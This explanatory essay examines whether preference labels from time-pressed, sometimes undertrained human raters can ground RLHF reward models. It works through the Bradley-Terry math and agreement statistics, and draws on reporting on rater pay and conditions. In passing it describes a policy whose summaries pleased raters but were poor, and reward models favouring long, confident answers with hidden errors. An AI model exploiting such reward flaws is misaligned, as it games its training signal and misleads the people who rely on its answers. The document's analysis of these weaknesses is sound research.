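# Whether Preference Data from Constrained Human Raters Can Ground Reward Models

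## How does a reward model learn from human choices, and what would it mean to ground one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to represent how good the answer is. To define what counts as good, a company pays raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt. Each recorded choice is called a preference label, and the reward model learns to predict these choices. Developers then adjust a language model, called the policy, until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

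Developers ask people to judge answers because nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. They ask for choices because, as Lambert puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Everything the policy learns about quality at this stage comes through those choices, so it matters a great deal what can be inferred from them.

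The method in its present form began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text. They gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and their raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those the posters had written. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. Their raters preferred the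 answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The rater's job had also become slower, because a page of claims about the world takes longer to judge than whether a robot has landed on its feet.

Developers still collect this kind of data. Google (2026), in a public summary of Gemini's training content, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Some developers buy no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing open reward model instead.

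### The three steps

The developer already has a language model that has learned to continue text, and has usually tuned it on example answers that people wrote. The policy starts as this model.

The developer then collects comparisons. The current policy, often along with other models, produces several answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better of two or ranks several. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Some projects also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, but Lambert notes that developers mostly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A chosen answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only judged it better than the alternatives shown.

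The developer then builds the reward model by copying the tuned language model and replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. Training adjusts this network until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage without a single human label on them. The score is not the whole reward, though. Stiennon and colleagues write it as

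R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the probability that the policy gives this answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for drift (the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart). If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at, say, 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer. It also keeps the policy close to the sort of text that the reward model met in training, and this matters because the scores are only estimates, fitted to what raters saw.

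### From choices to scores

Halfway through its training, a reward model might score two answers to the same question. Answer A is short and correct, and it scores 0.5. Answer B is longer and confidently worded but contains an error that takes four minutes to find, and it scores 1.5.

To turn the scores into a prediction about raters, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores, through a logistic curve:

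P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(B) − r(A)

With a gap of 1, this comes to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose B. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the points gap between two players gives the odds of a win. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 100.5 and 101.5 would also give 0.73. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams both shift the scale after training so that human-written answers have an average score of zero.

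The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(the answer that the rater chose)

averaged over all the pairs. If the next rater chooses B, as predicted, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the next rater finds the error and chooses A, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each label moves the gap, and the size of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the other outcome. An expected choice of B widens the gap with a force of 0.27, while a surprising choice of A narrows it with a force of 0.73.

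If 100 raters compare the pair and 73 choose B, the pushes towards B add up to 73 × 0.27 and the pushes towards A to 27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the gap settles at 1. In general, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses B, which is the vote share expressed on another scale. If 90 of the 100 raters chose B, the gap would be 2.2.

No developer asks 100 raters about each pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons because of cost. The network therefore has to estimate the odds from similar pairs, and it learns which features of an answer tend to go with winning. If long, confident answers win more often than not, the network will generally score such answers higher, including ones no rater has seen.

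The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each answer has a single score. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats a third answer C with probability 0.73, each score gap is 1, so A's score is 2 above C's and A must beat C with probability 0.88. Real raters' choices may not fit this pattern. Lambert says in his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that human preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can form cycles when the material is complex, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He adds that the single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface they use.

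On the logistic curve, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, and with a gap of 10 practically nobody should choose the worse answer. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the case, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of choosing the better answer is 0.71 instead of 0.73 for a gap of 1, and it never exceeds 0.95. The loss functions that Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams give for text make no such allowance, which in any case would not cover raters whose errors lean in a particular direction.

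### What would count as ground

People who say that human choices ground a reward model may mean any of three things, and the pair of answers pulls them apart.

They may mean only that the reward model predicts these raters' choices. A developer can check this by keeping some labels out of training and measuring how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Ouyang and colleagues also held out whole groups of raters. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels were used in training, and 69.6% of those made by held-out raters. So the reward models had learned something that carries over from one rater to another, at least among contractors from the same hiring process. In the example, the reward model correctly predicts that B will get 73 votes.

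A stronger claim is that the reward model ranks outputs as considered judgement would. Considered judgement is what a rater would say with enough time, information, competence and freedom to answer as they wish. Suppose the 100 raters had a minute each. If the same people had ten minutes and a search engine, perhaps 95 of them would choose A (the numbers are invented, but the direction is hard to doubt). On considered judgement, A should outscore B by nearly 3 points, but the reward model has B ahead by 1. The reward model still reproduced its labels exactly, and it would score perfectly on fresh labels from the same raters with the same minute each. A high score on that kind of test is therefore evidence about considered judgement only if there is already reason to think that the raters' choices reflect it.

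Random errors and systematic biases can both open this gap. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, departs from considered judgement in no consistent direction, while a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers, departs from it in a consistent one. Both reach the loss function as one answer marked "chosen" and another marked "rejected", but only random errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows. Most of the 73 votes for B look like bias, because the raters all lacked the same four minutes and the same features impressed them.

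Something like this happened in a predecessor of the summarisation project, which trained a policy whose summaries pleased the raters but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues report that they responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to each rater. Afterwards, their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that training can bring raters' judgements close to those of the people who set the task. It is weaker evidence about considered judgement in general, partly because the researchers' opinion is only a stand-in for it, and partly because someone judging a summary of a Reddit post can see the post, whereas finding the error in answer B may require a source that the rater does not have.

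A rater may also have no considered judgement to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that RLHF assumes both that each rater holds a preference and that the task captures it. They think this is a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views, as in many comparisons with a clear difference in quality. They worry about questions such as political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may form an opinion on the spot or have none. Extra time might then create a preference instead of uncovering one. A and B are an easy case in this respect because there is an error that a rater can find.

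The most ambitious claim is that the reward model represents what the people affected want. Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to make it. They say that they aligned their model to a group of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source. Even perfectly careful rating would not settle whether the claim is true, because the raters may want something different from the people who asked the question. If every rater takes the ten minutes and chooses A, the people who asked may still be beginners who can't use two terse lines and would have preferred a longer answer without the mistake.

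Good practice depends on which of these a developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers may overrule them, and it makes sense to screen out applicants who disagree with the researchers, as OpenAI did with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. If raters represent the public, the same screening removes the independence they were recruited for. Coyne also observes that OpenAI's instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. A conscientious rater could have read that as asking for company policy, community opinion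 or their own view, and the preference label would not show which.

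## Under what conditions do raters work?

A preference label doesn't record how long the rater took, what the job paid or whether the instructions made sense, and the developers of current models publish little about any of this. The public evidence comes from a union survey, interviews with workers, leaked documents and a few older research papers. Conditions seem to vary widely. Some workers get about five minutes for a task and $15 an hour, while companies advertise other rating jobs at $50 or more.

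### The union survey

The main source on American workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America trade union. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July of that year and interviewed 15 of them.

Median pay was $15 an hour among the 137 respondents whose wages were counted. Part-time employees earned a little less, and full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. These rates cover paid hours only. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time. For someone on the median wage and the median 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours lower the real rate to about $13.60.

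Employers gave 69% of respondents an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of these workers said this was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason at least once in a while, and a third did so every week. One interviewee, a former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the worker was not paid for it.

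According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. But that figure counts everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including 37% who said this happened at least once a month. Another 46% said it happened several times a week or more, which is closer to what most people would mean by "regularly". Only 15% called their training highly effective. One worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses they rated each day.

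Employers also monitor the work closely without always explaining what they are looking for. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and some interviewees never learned why. Workers in this position have a motive to choose the answer they think the reviewer wants, regardless of their own judgment.

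AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not survey a representative sample of raters. They tested the questions on union members and then spread the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in. The union was also campaigning for better pay at one of the main employers. Some respondents compared chatbot answers, but others rated search results, wrote content or checked videos for rule-breaking, and the published figures do not separate them. One of the most striking complaints, about having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, is not about preference labeling.

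The survey can't be used to estimate what share of preference labels come from hurried, undertrained people. It is much better evidence that such conditions exist at the firms supplying the large developers, since most respondents who named an employer worked for a handful of these firms, and complaints about time recur across several of them.

### Google's raters

The accounts most relevant to reward models concern Google, which hires thousands of people through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic to rate and moderate the output of its Gemini chatbot and other AI products. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees in 2025. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces part of the article, in which one rater describes doing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and having panic attacks from the pressure. A contractor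 on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day at five minutes a task. Another recalled the head of Google's rating projects warning staff that they would lose their jobs unless they reduced their task times.

These raters seem to have been well educated. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, relays a report that the more than 200 workers whom GlobalLogic dismissed had advanced degrees and experience in teaching, writing or research. But their instructions could keep them from using that expertise. In a filmed interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater and union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research would yield too few data points. If he is right, some of the judgements meant to correct Gemini were partly based on its own answers.

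Until late 2024, Google's guidance was for raters to pass specialised material to someone with the right expertise. Google then began encouraging raters to judge the parts they could follow. Under the newer guidance, a rater who does not understand tax law would judge an answer about it by its prose.

### A better-resourced project

Developers can take more care, as OpenAI did with *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that searched the web and answered questions with references. The contractors were mostly university-educated. They had to pass a trial that researchers checked by hand, they worked from a 17-page manual, and they spent about ten minutes per comparison on average.

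OpenAI designed a seven-step procedure for its contractors. The contractor read the question, then the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer was. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor compared the two on several criteria, such as unsupported information and coherence, and then judged which was more useful overall. Raters who had to check an answer claim by claim would have had a fair chance of catching the hidden error in answer B, the long and confident one from the earlier example.

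In practice the procedure was looser. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step only 10% of the time and could otherwise go straight to the verdict. The researchers did not require them to check facts independently, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Contractors instead judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, so an error repeated by a respectable source would have counted as supported. Of everything the contractors recorded, the researchers used only the overall verdict for training, with "much better" and "better" merged. They tried teaching the reward model to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

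The GlobalLogic rater had at most ten minutes, whereas WebGPT's contractors averaged ten minutes per comparison and could spend twenty on a hard one and three on an easy one. WebGPT's contractors could also see the sources behind each answer, which saved them much of the searching.

When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, the vast majority of respondents said that they enjoyed the job and that the pay was fair, although a significant minority found it repetitive. This survey was biased too, because it left out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks, and OpenAI was questioning people to whom it gave work. The union heard disproportionately from unhappy raters and OpenAI heard only from those who had stayed, so neither gives a good estimate of how a typical rater feels.

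### The expert market

Since then, developers have spent much more on expert labour. Fortune (2025) reports that Scale AI began with many contractors labelling text and images, and gradually took on better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees. OpenAI turned increasingly to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts for AI developers.

Mercor's pay figures are far above anything in the union survey. The company told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*), and it advertised up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry. The average is Mercor's own and covers many kinds of work. The psychiatry job, for example, includes designing clinical scenarios as well as judging answers. The closest match to an ordinary rater is probably what Mercor calls a generalist, who reviews AI output for errors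 and earns $50 an hour. Other platforms have paid much less for similar work. A freelance journalist who rated chatbot responses against a rubric on Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20.

Raters can also earn less than the advertised rate. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend who wrote and corrected maths problems on Outlier for an advertised $50 an hour. Half of the tasks assigned to workers there were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. The platform paid nothing for a problem that the model solved too quickly, or for two hours of onboarding. If he split his paid time evenly between the two kinds of task, he averaged $37.50 an hour before counting unpaid hours. His work was not preference labelling, which Outlier also sells.

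Higher pay does not guarantee more time either. bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked through one of these brokers for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost her pay on assignments that ran over. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the rubrics, which kept changing, and experienced professionals openly worried that one badly rated task would end their contract.

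This is one person's story about one project, but it matches the Outlier worker's account of tasks that expired without pay. The hard cut-off matters more than the hourly rate, because a rater who needs two more minutes to be sure must either answer now or lose the whole fee. An expert on $100 an hour loses more by timing out than someone on $15.

### Ratings written by AI or chosen at random

The most detailed recent reporting concerns OpenAI. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media article based partly on leaked documents, Cox (2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted, then score several versions of the reply from one to seven. These scores are easy to turn into preferences, because the higher-scoring version counts as the winner.

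One of these contractors called the work, which paid over $50 an hour, "very rote" and said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives these details and adds that the raters look for flattery, emojis and a patronising tone but do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. On this project, answer B would lose nothing for an error that takes four minutes to find. OpenAI may well have other teams for accuracy, but whether the error counts against B would then depend on how OpenAI combines the teams' scores, which it has not explained.

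A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of OpenAI's contractors had been using a chatbot to do their work. Three contractors described the projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. Two of the three said that employers had removed workers for using AI. One said this happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, replied that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

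Raters who use chatbots are hard to catch. Under the instructions, reviewers may not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. The first two signs can appear only in written feedback. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on it leaves no prose to inspect, and can avoid suspicious timing by waiting a few minutes before clicking. The dismissals therefore show that some raters use chatbots, but they are very little help in estimating how common this is when raters only choose between answers.

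A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described to Cox paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst answer. In the fuller quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That may be too optimistic, because when a pair has only one rater, as most of InstructGPT's did, no other rating can outvote a bad one. But this account comes from a single anonymous source, and nobody has published an estimate of how many raters behave this way.

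### What laboratories disclose

Developers used to publish more about their raters. Stiennon and colleagues reported that they hired and trained their own raters, and published the results of an optional, anonymous survey of the raters' backgrounds, which showed that they were disproportionately white and American. To choose contractors for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues checked whether candidates flagged the same sensitive material as the researchers did, scored the candidates' example answers, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. They chose about 40 people, three-quarters of them under 35 and nine in ten with a university degree. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers publish about their training data, recounts these figures but found no further information of this kind for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

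The way companies now hire raters makes it hard for outsiders to fill the gap. CBS News notes that job postings usually don't name the AI developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Responsibility is also divided. When GlobalLogic's raters complained, Google replied that GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Wired.

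To judge a current reward model, it would help to know how many minutes its raters spent on each comparison, whether they lost pay for exceeding a time limit, how many people judged each pair, and how much work the developer discarded as careless or machine-written. No developer is known to publish all of this for a current flagship model. Critics and defenders therefore can't assume they know whether its labels came from people with five minutes and a threat of dismissal or from people with WebGPT's manual. Experiments can measure how haste or poor instructions affect raters' choices, but only the developer knows which experiments resemble the conditions under which its own data was collected.

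## How consistent are raters with one another and with themselves?

Two raters who compare the same pair of answers usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Fairly accurate raters can disagree this often through chance errors alone, and so can perfectly careful raters with different tastes. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask the same person the same question again. The little evidence of this kind suggests that raters also disagree with themselves.

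### Agreement between raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper on RLHF, reports one of the lowest figures, an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The researchers called this poor. The figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. It rests on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a bad sample because the reward model also did worse on them than on the rest of the test set. The researchers had let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and had not expected them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

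OpenAI guided its InstructGPT contractors more closely, as it had on the summarisation project. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to explain the high agreement, although one group may have judged more difficult outputs than the other.

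Newer datasets fall in much the same range. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when giving a single overall preference. Agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately, so part of the disagreement was probably about how to trade one against the other. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 comparisons. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports about 80%, for legal answers judged with a rubric, but it checked only 5% of its 1,331 pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has the largest of these checks, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

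Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checking test material agreed on one question 97.75% of the time. Each gave the same answer for almost every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was −0.01. When the same two people had to pick out all the acceptable replies to a request, they chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time.

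Pairwise choices mostly avoid this problem. If neither side is chosen much more often than the other, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement rate, minus one. The research-report experts' raw agreement of 71.4% therefore gives a kappa of 0.43. Their kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35), as one would expect if some disagreement comes from taste.

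### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability p on every pair, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For InstructGPT's agreement rate of 73%, 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and p is 84%. An agreement rate of 63% gives a p of 75.5%. A rater who is right five times out of six will therefore disagree with an equally accurate rater on more than a quarter of pairs, so low agreement does not by itself show that raters are bad.

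Anthropic's figure of 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so the accuracy estimate of 75.5% is right only if both groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right 66% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would have been 63%.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious to everyone and raters can only guess on the rest, they are right 75% of the time and agree 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Unequal difficulty always inflates the estimate. When every pair is either obvious or a toss-up, as in this example, accuracy is no higher than the agreement rate. InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 73% to 84%, provided that raters do no worse than chance on any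 pair.

This range also shows how well a reward model could do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. But that bound holds only in the extreme case where every pair is either obvious or a toss-up. If all the pairs were equally hard, a model that always chose the right answer would match 83% of the individual labels and about 92% of the majority votes among three experts. Some of the model's errors may therefore be avoidable, even if they look like the result of human disagreement.

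Shared mistakes distort the inference more. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 hurried raters chose answer B and missed its error. Two of the 100 raters picked at random would agree 61% of the time, and the formula would put their accuracy at 73%. But on considered judgement A is better, so their accuracy is 27%. The equation has two solutions, p and 1 − p, because raters agree equally often whether 73% of them make the same mistake or 73% avoid it. The agreement rate therefore can't show which solution is correct.

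Finally, a comparison may have no right answer. Two people who each know exactly what they like can disagree on a third of all pairs without either making a mistake.

### Why raters disagree

To study agreement between raters, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

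"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair of answers "diverging" if raters disagreed on which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed and recorded the apparent causes. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

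| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining causes of disagreement involved refusals, which divided raters far more often in MultiPref. In a typical dispute over length, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters also disagreed about a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a database server, because one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line.

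Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' errors. The rate of disagreement is weak evidence for this, because four raters who each made independent errors on 16% of pairs would split on about half of the pairs. The conclusion therefore depends on how the researchers read individual examples. Their reading is persuasive for the database prompt, where both interpretations are legitimate. It is less persuasive for length, because raters may have chosen between a longer and a shorter answer for some other reason. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6. In a quarter of the HelpSteer2 sample, at least part of the disagreement came from an error in an answer, which some raters may have missed.

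### Asking the same rater twice

Raters who disagree because of settled tastes should repeat their own choices much more reliably than they match other people's. If random errors cause the disagreement, raters should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another. Developers could compare the two rates to help distinguish these causes, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

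*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 pairwise comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which chance could easily produce. On the other comparisons, they repeated it in 34 of 46 (74%). The researchers decided to test their models only on pairs where someone had called an answer "much better".

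A rate of 68% is no higher than the agreement between different people in several of the projects above. This is weak evidence against the idea that most disagreement comes from stable differences in taste. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, even before accounting for the small number of raters (ten), and the rates being compared come from different tasks. A good test would measure raters' agreement with themselves and with one another on the same pairs.

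Raters can also be highly self-consistent without understanding the task in the same way. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean actionable. Each could repeat every choice while disagreeing with the other two. The remedy would be clearer instructions, and it would be a mistake to treat the disagreement as a difference in values.

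### People without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues summarise three strands of survey research on unstable answers, which dates back to the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure. Answers from people who hold no opinion are called non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, explained that people give such answers because they want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers also changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

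The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, in which people often care about the considerations in a question but work out a preference only when asked, using whatever comes to mind. These constructed preferences depend on wording and context. People choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate. They may also choose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they rejected.

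These findings don't necessarily apply to people who rate AI answers, because comparing two answers on a screen is easier than forming a view on an abstract policy question. Ghafouri and colleagues expect trouble mainly on value-laden subjects, such as harm.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two existing datasets to see whether raters were consistent with themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

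Neither percentage reliably measures how often raters contradict themselves, because pairs were matched by prompt and the answers could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so some raters may have been rightly giving different scores to different answers. For PRISM, the paper's appendix also gives a higher rate at the same similarity threshold, with 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, though the higher rate fits better with its finding that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs.

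The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged only three pairs equivalent and thought the prompts in the other four deserved different scores. In one of those four, the first prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second also asked for the injuries. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" are cases where a rater correctly rated the worse prompt as more harmful.

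The three equivalent pairs give better evidence. Raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But a single researcher still decided which prompts were equivalent. Some raters may have seen a real difference in intent between the reactor prompts, because one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

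Some PRISM raters also scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. One rater gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

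The researchers selected all 44 examples for being inconsistent, so the examples don't show how often raters change their scores. Estimating that would require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores. The proportions in each category are also weak evidence about the raters' psychology, because the researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

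A rater's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another may have become a harsher marker but still prefer it to the same rival. Raters also differ in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts gave aesthetic scores from 1 to 5. Their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts who made pairwise choices agreed more closely with one another. However, a small shift in opinion can reverse a choice between two nearly equal answers while barely moving a score. The PRISM and PluriHarms percentages therefore can't be converted into an error rate for preference labels.

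### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that less consistent raters tend to judge prompts as less harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, collecting more labels won't cancel out their errors.

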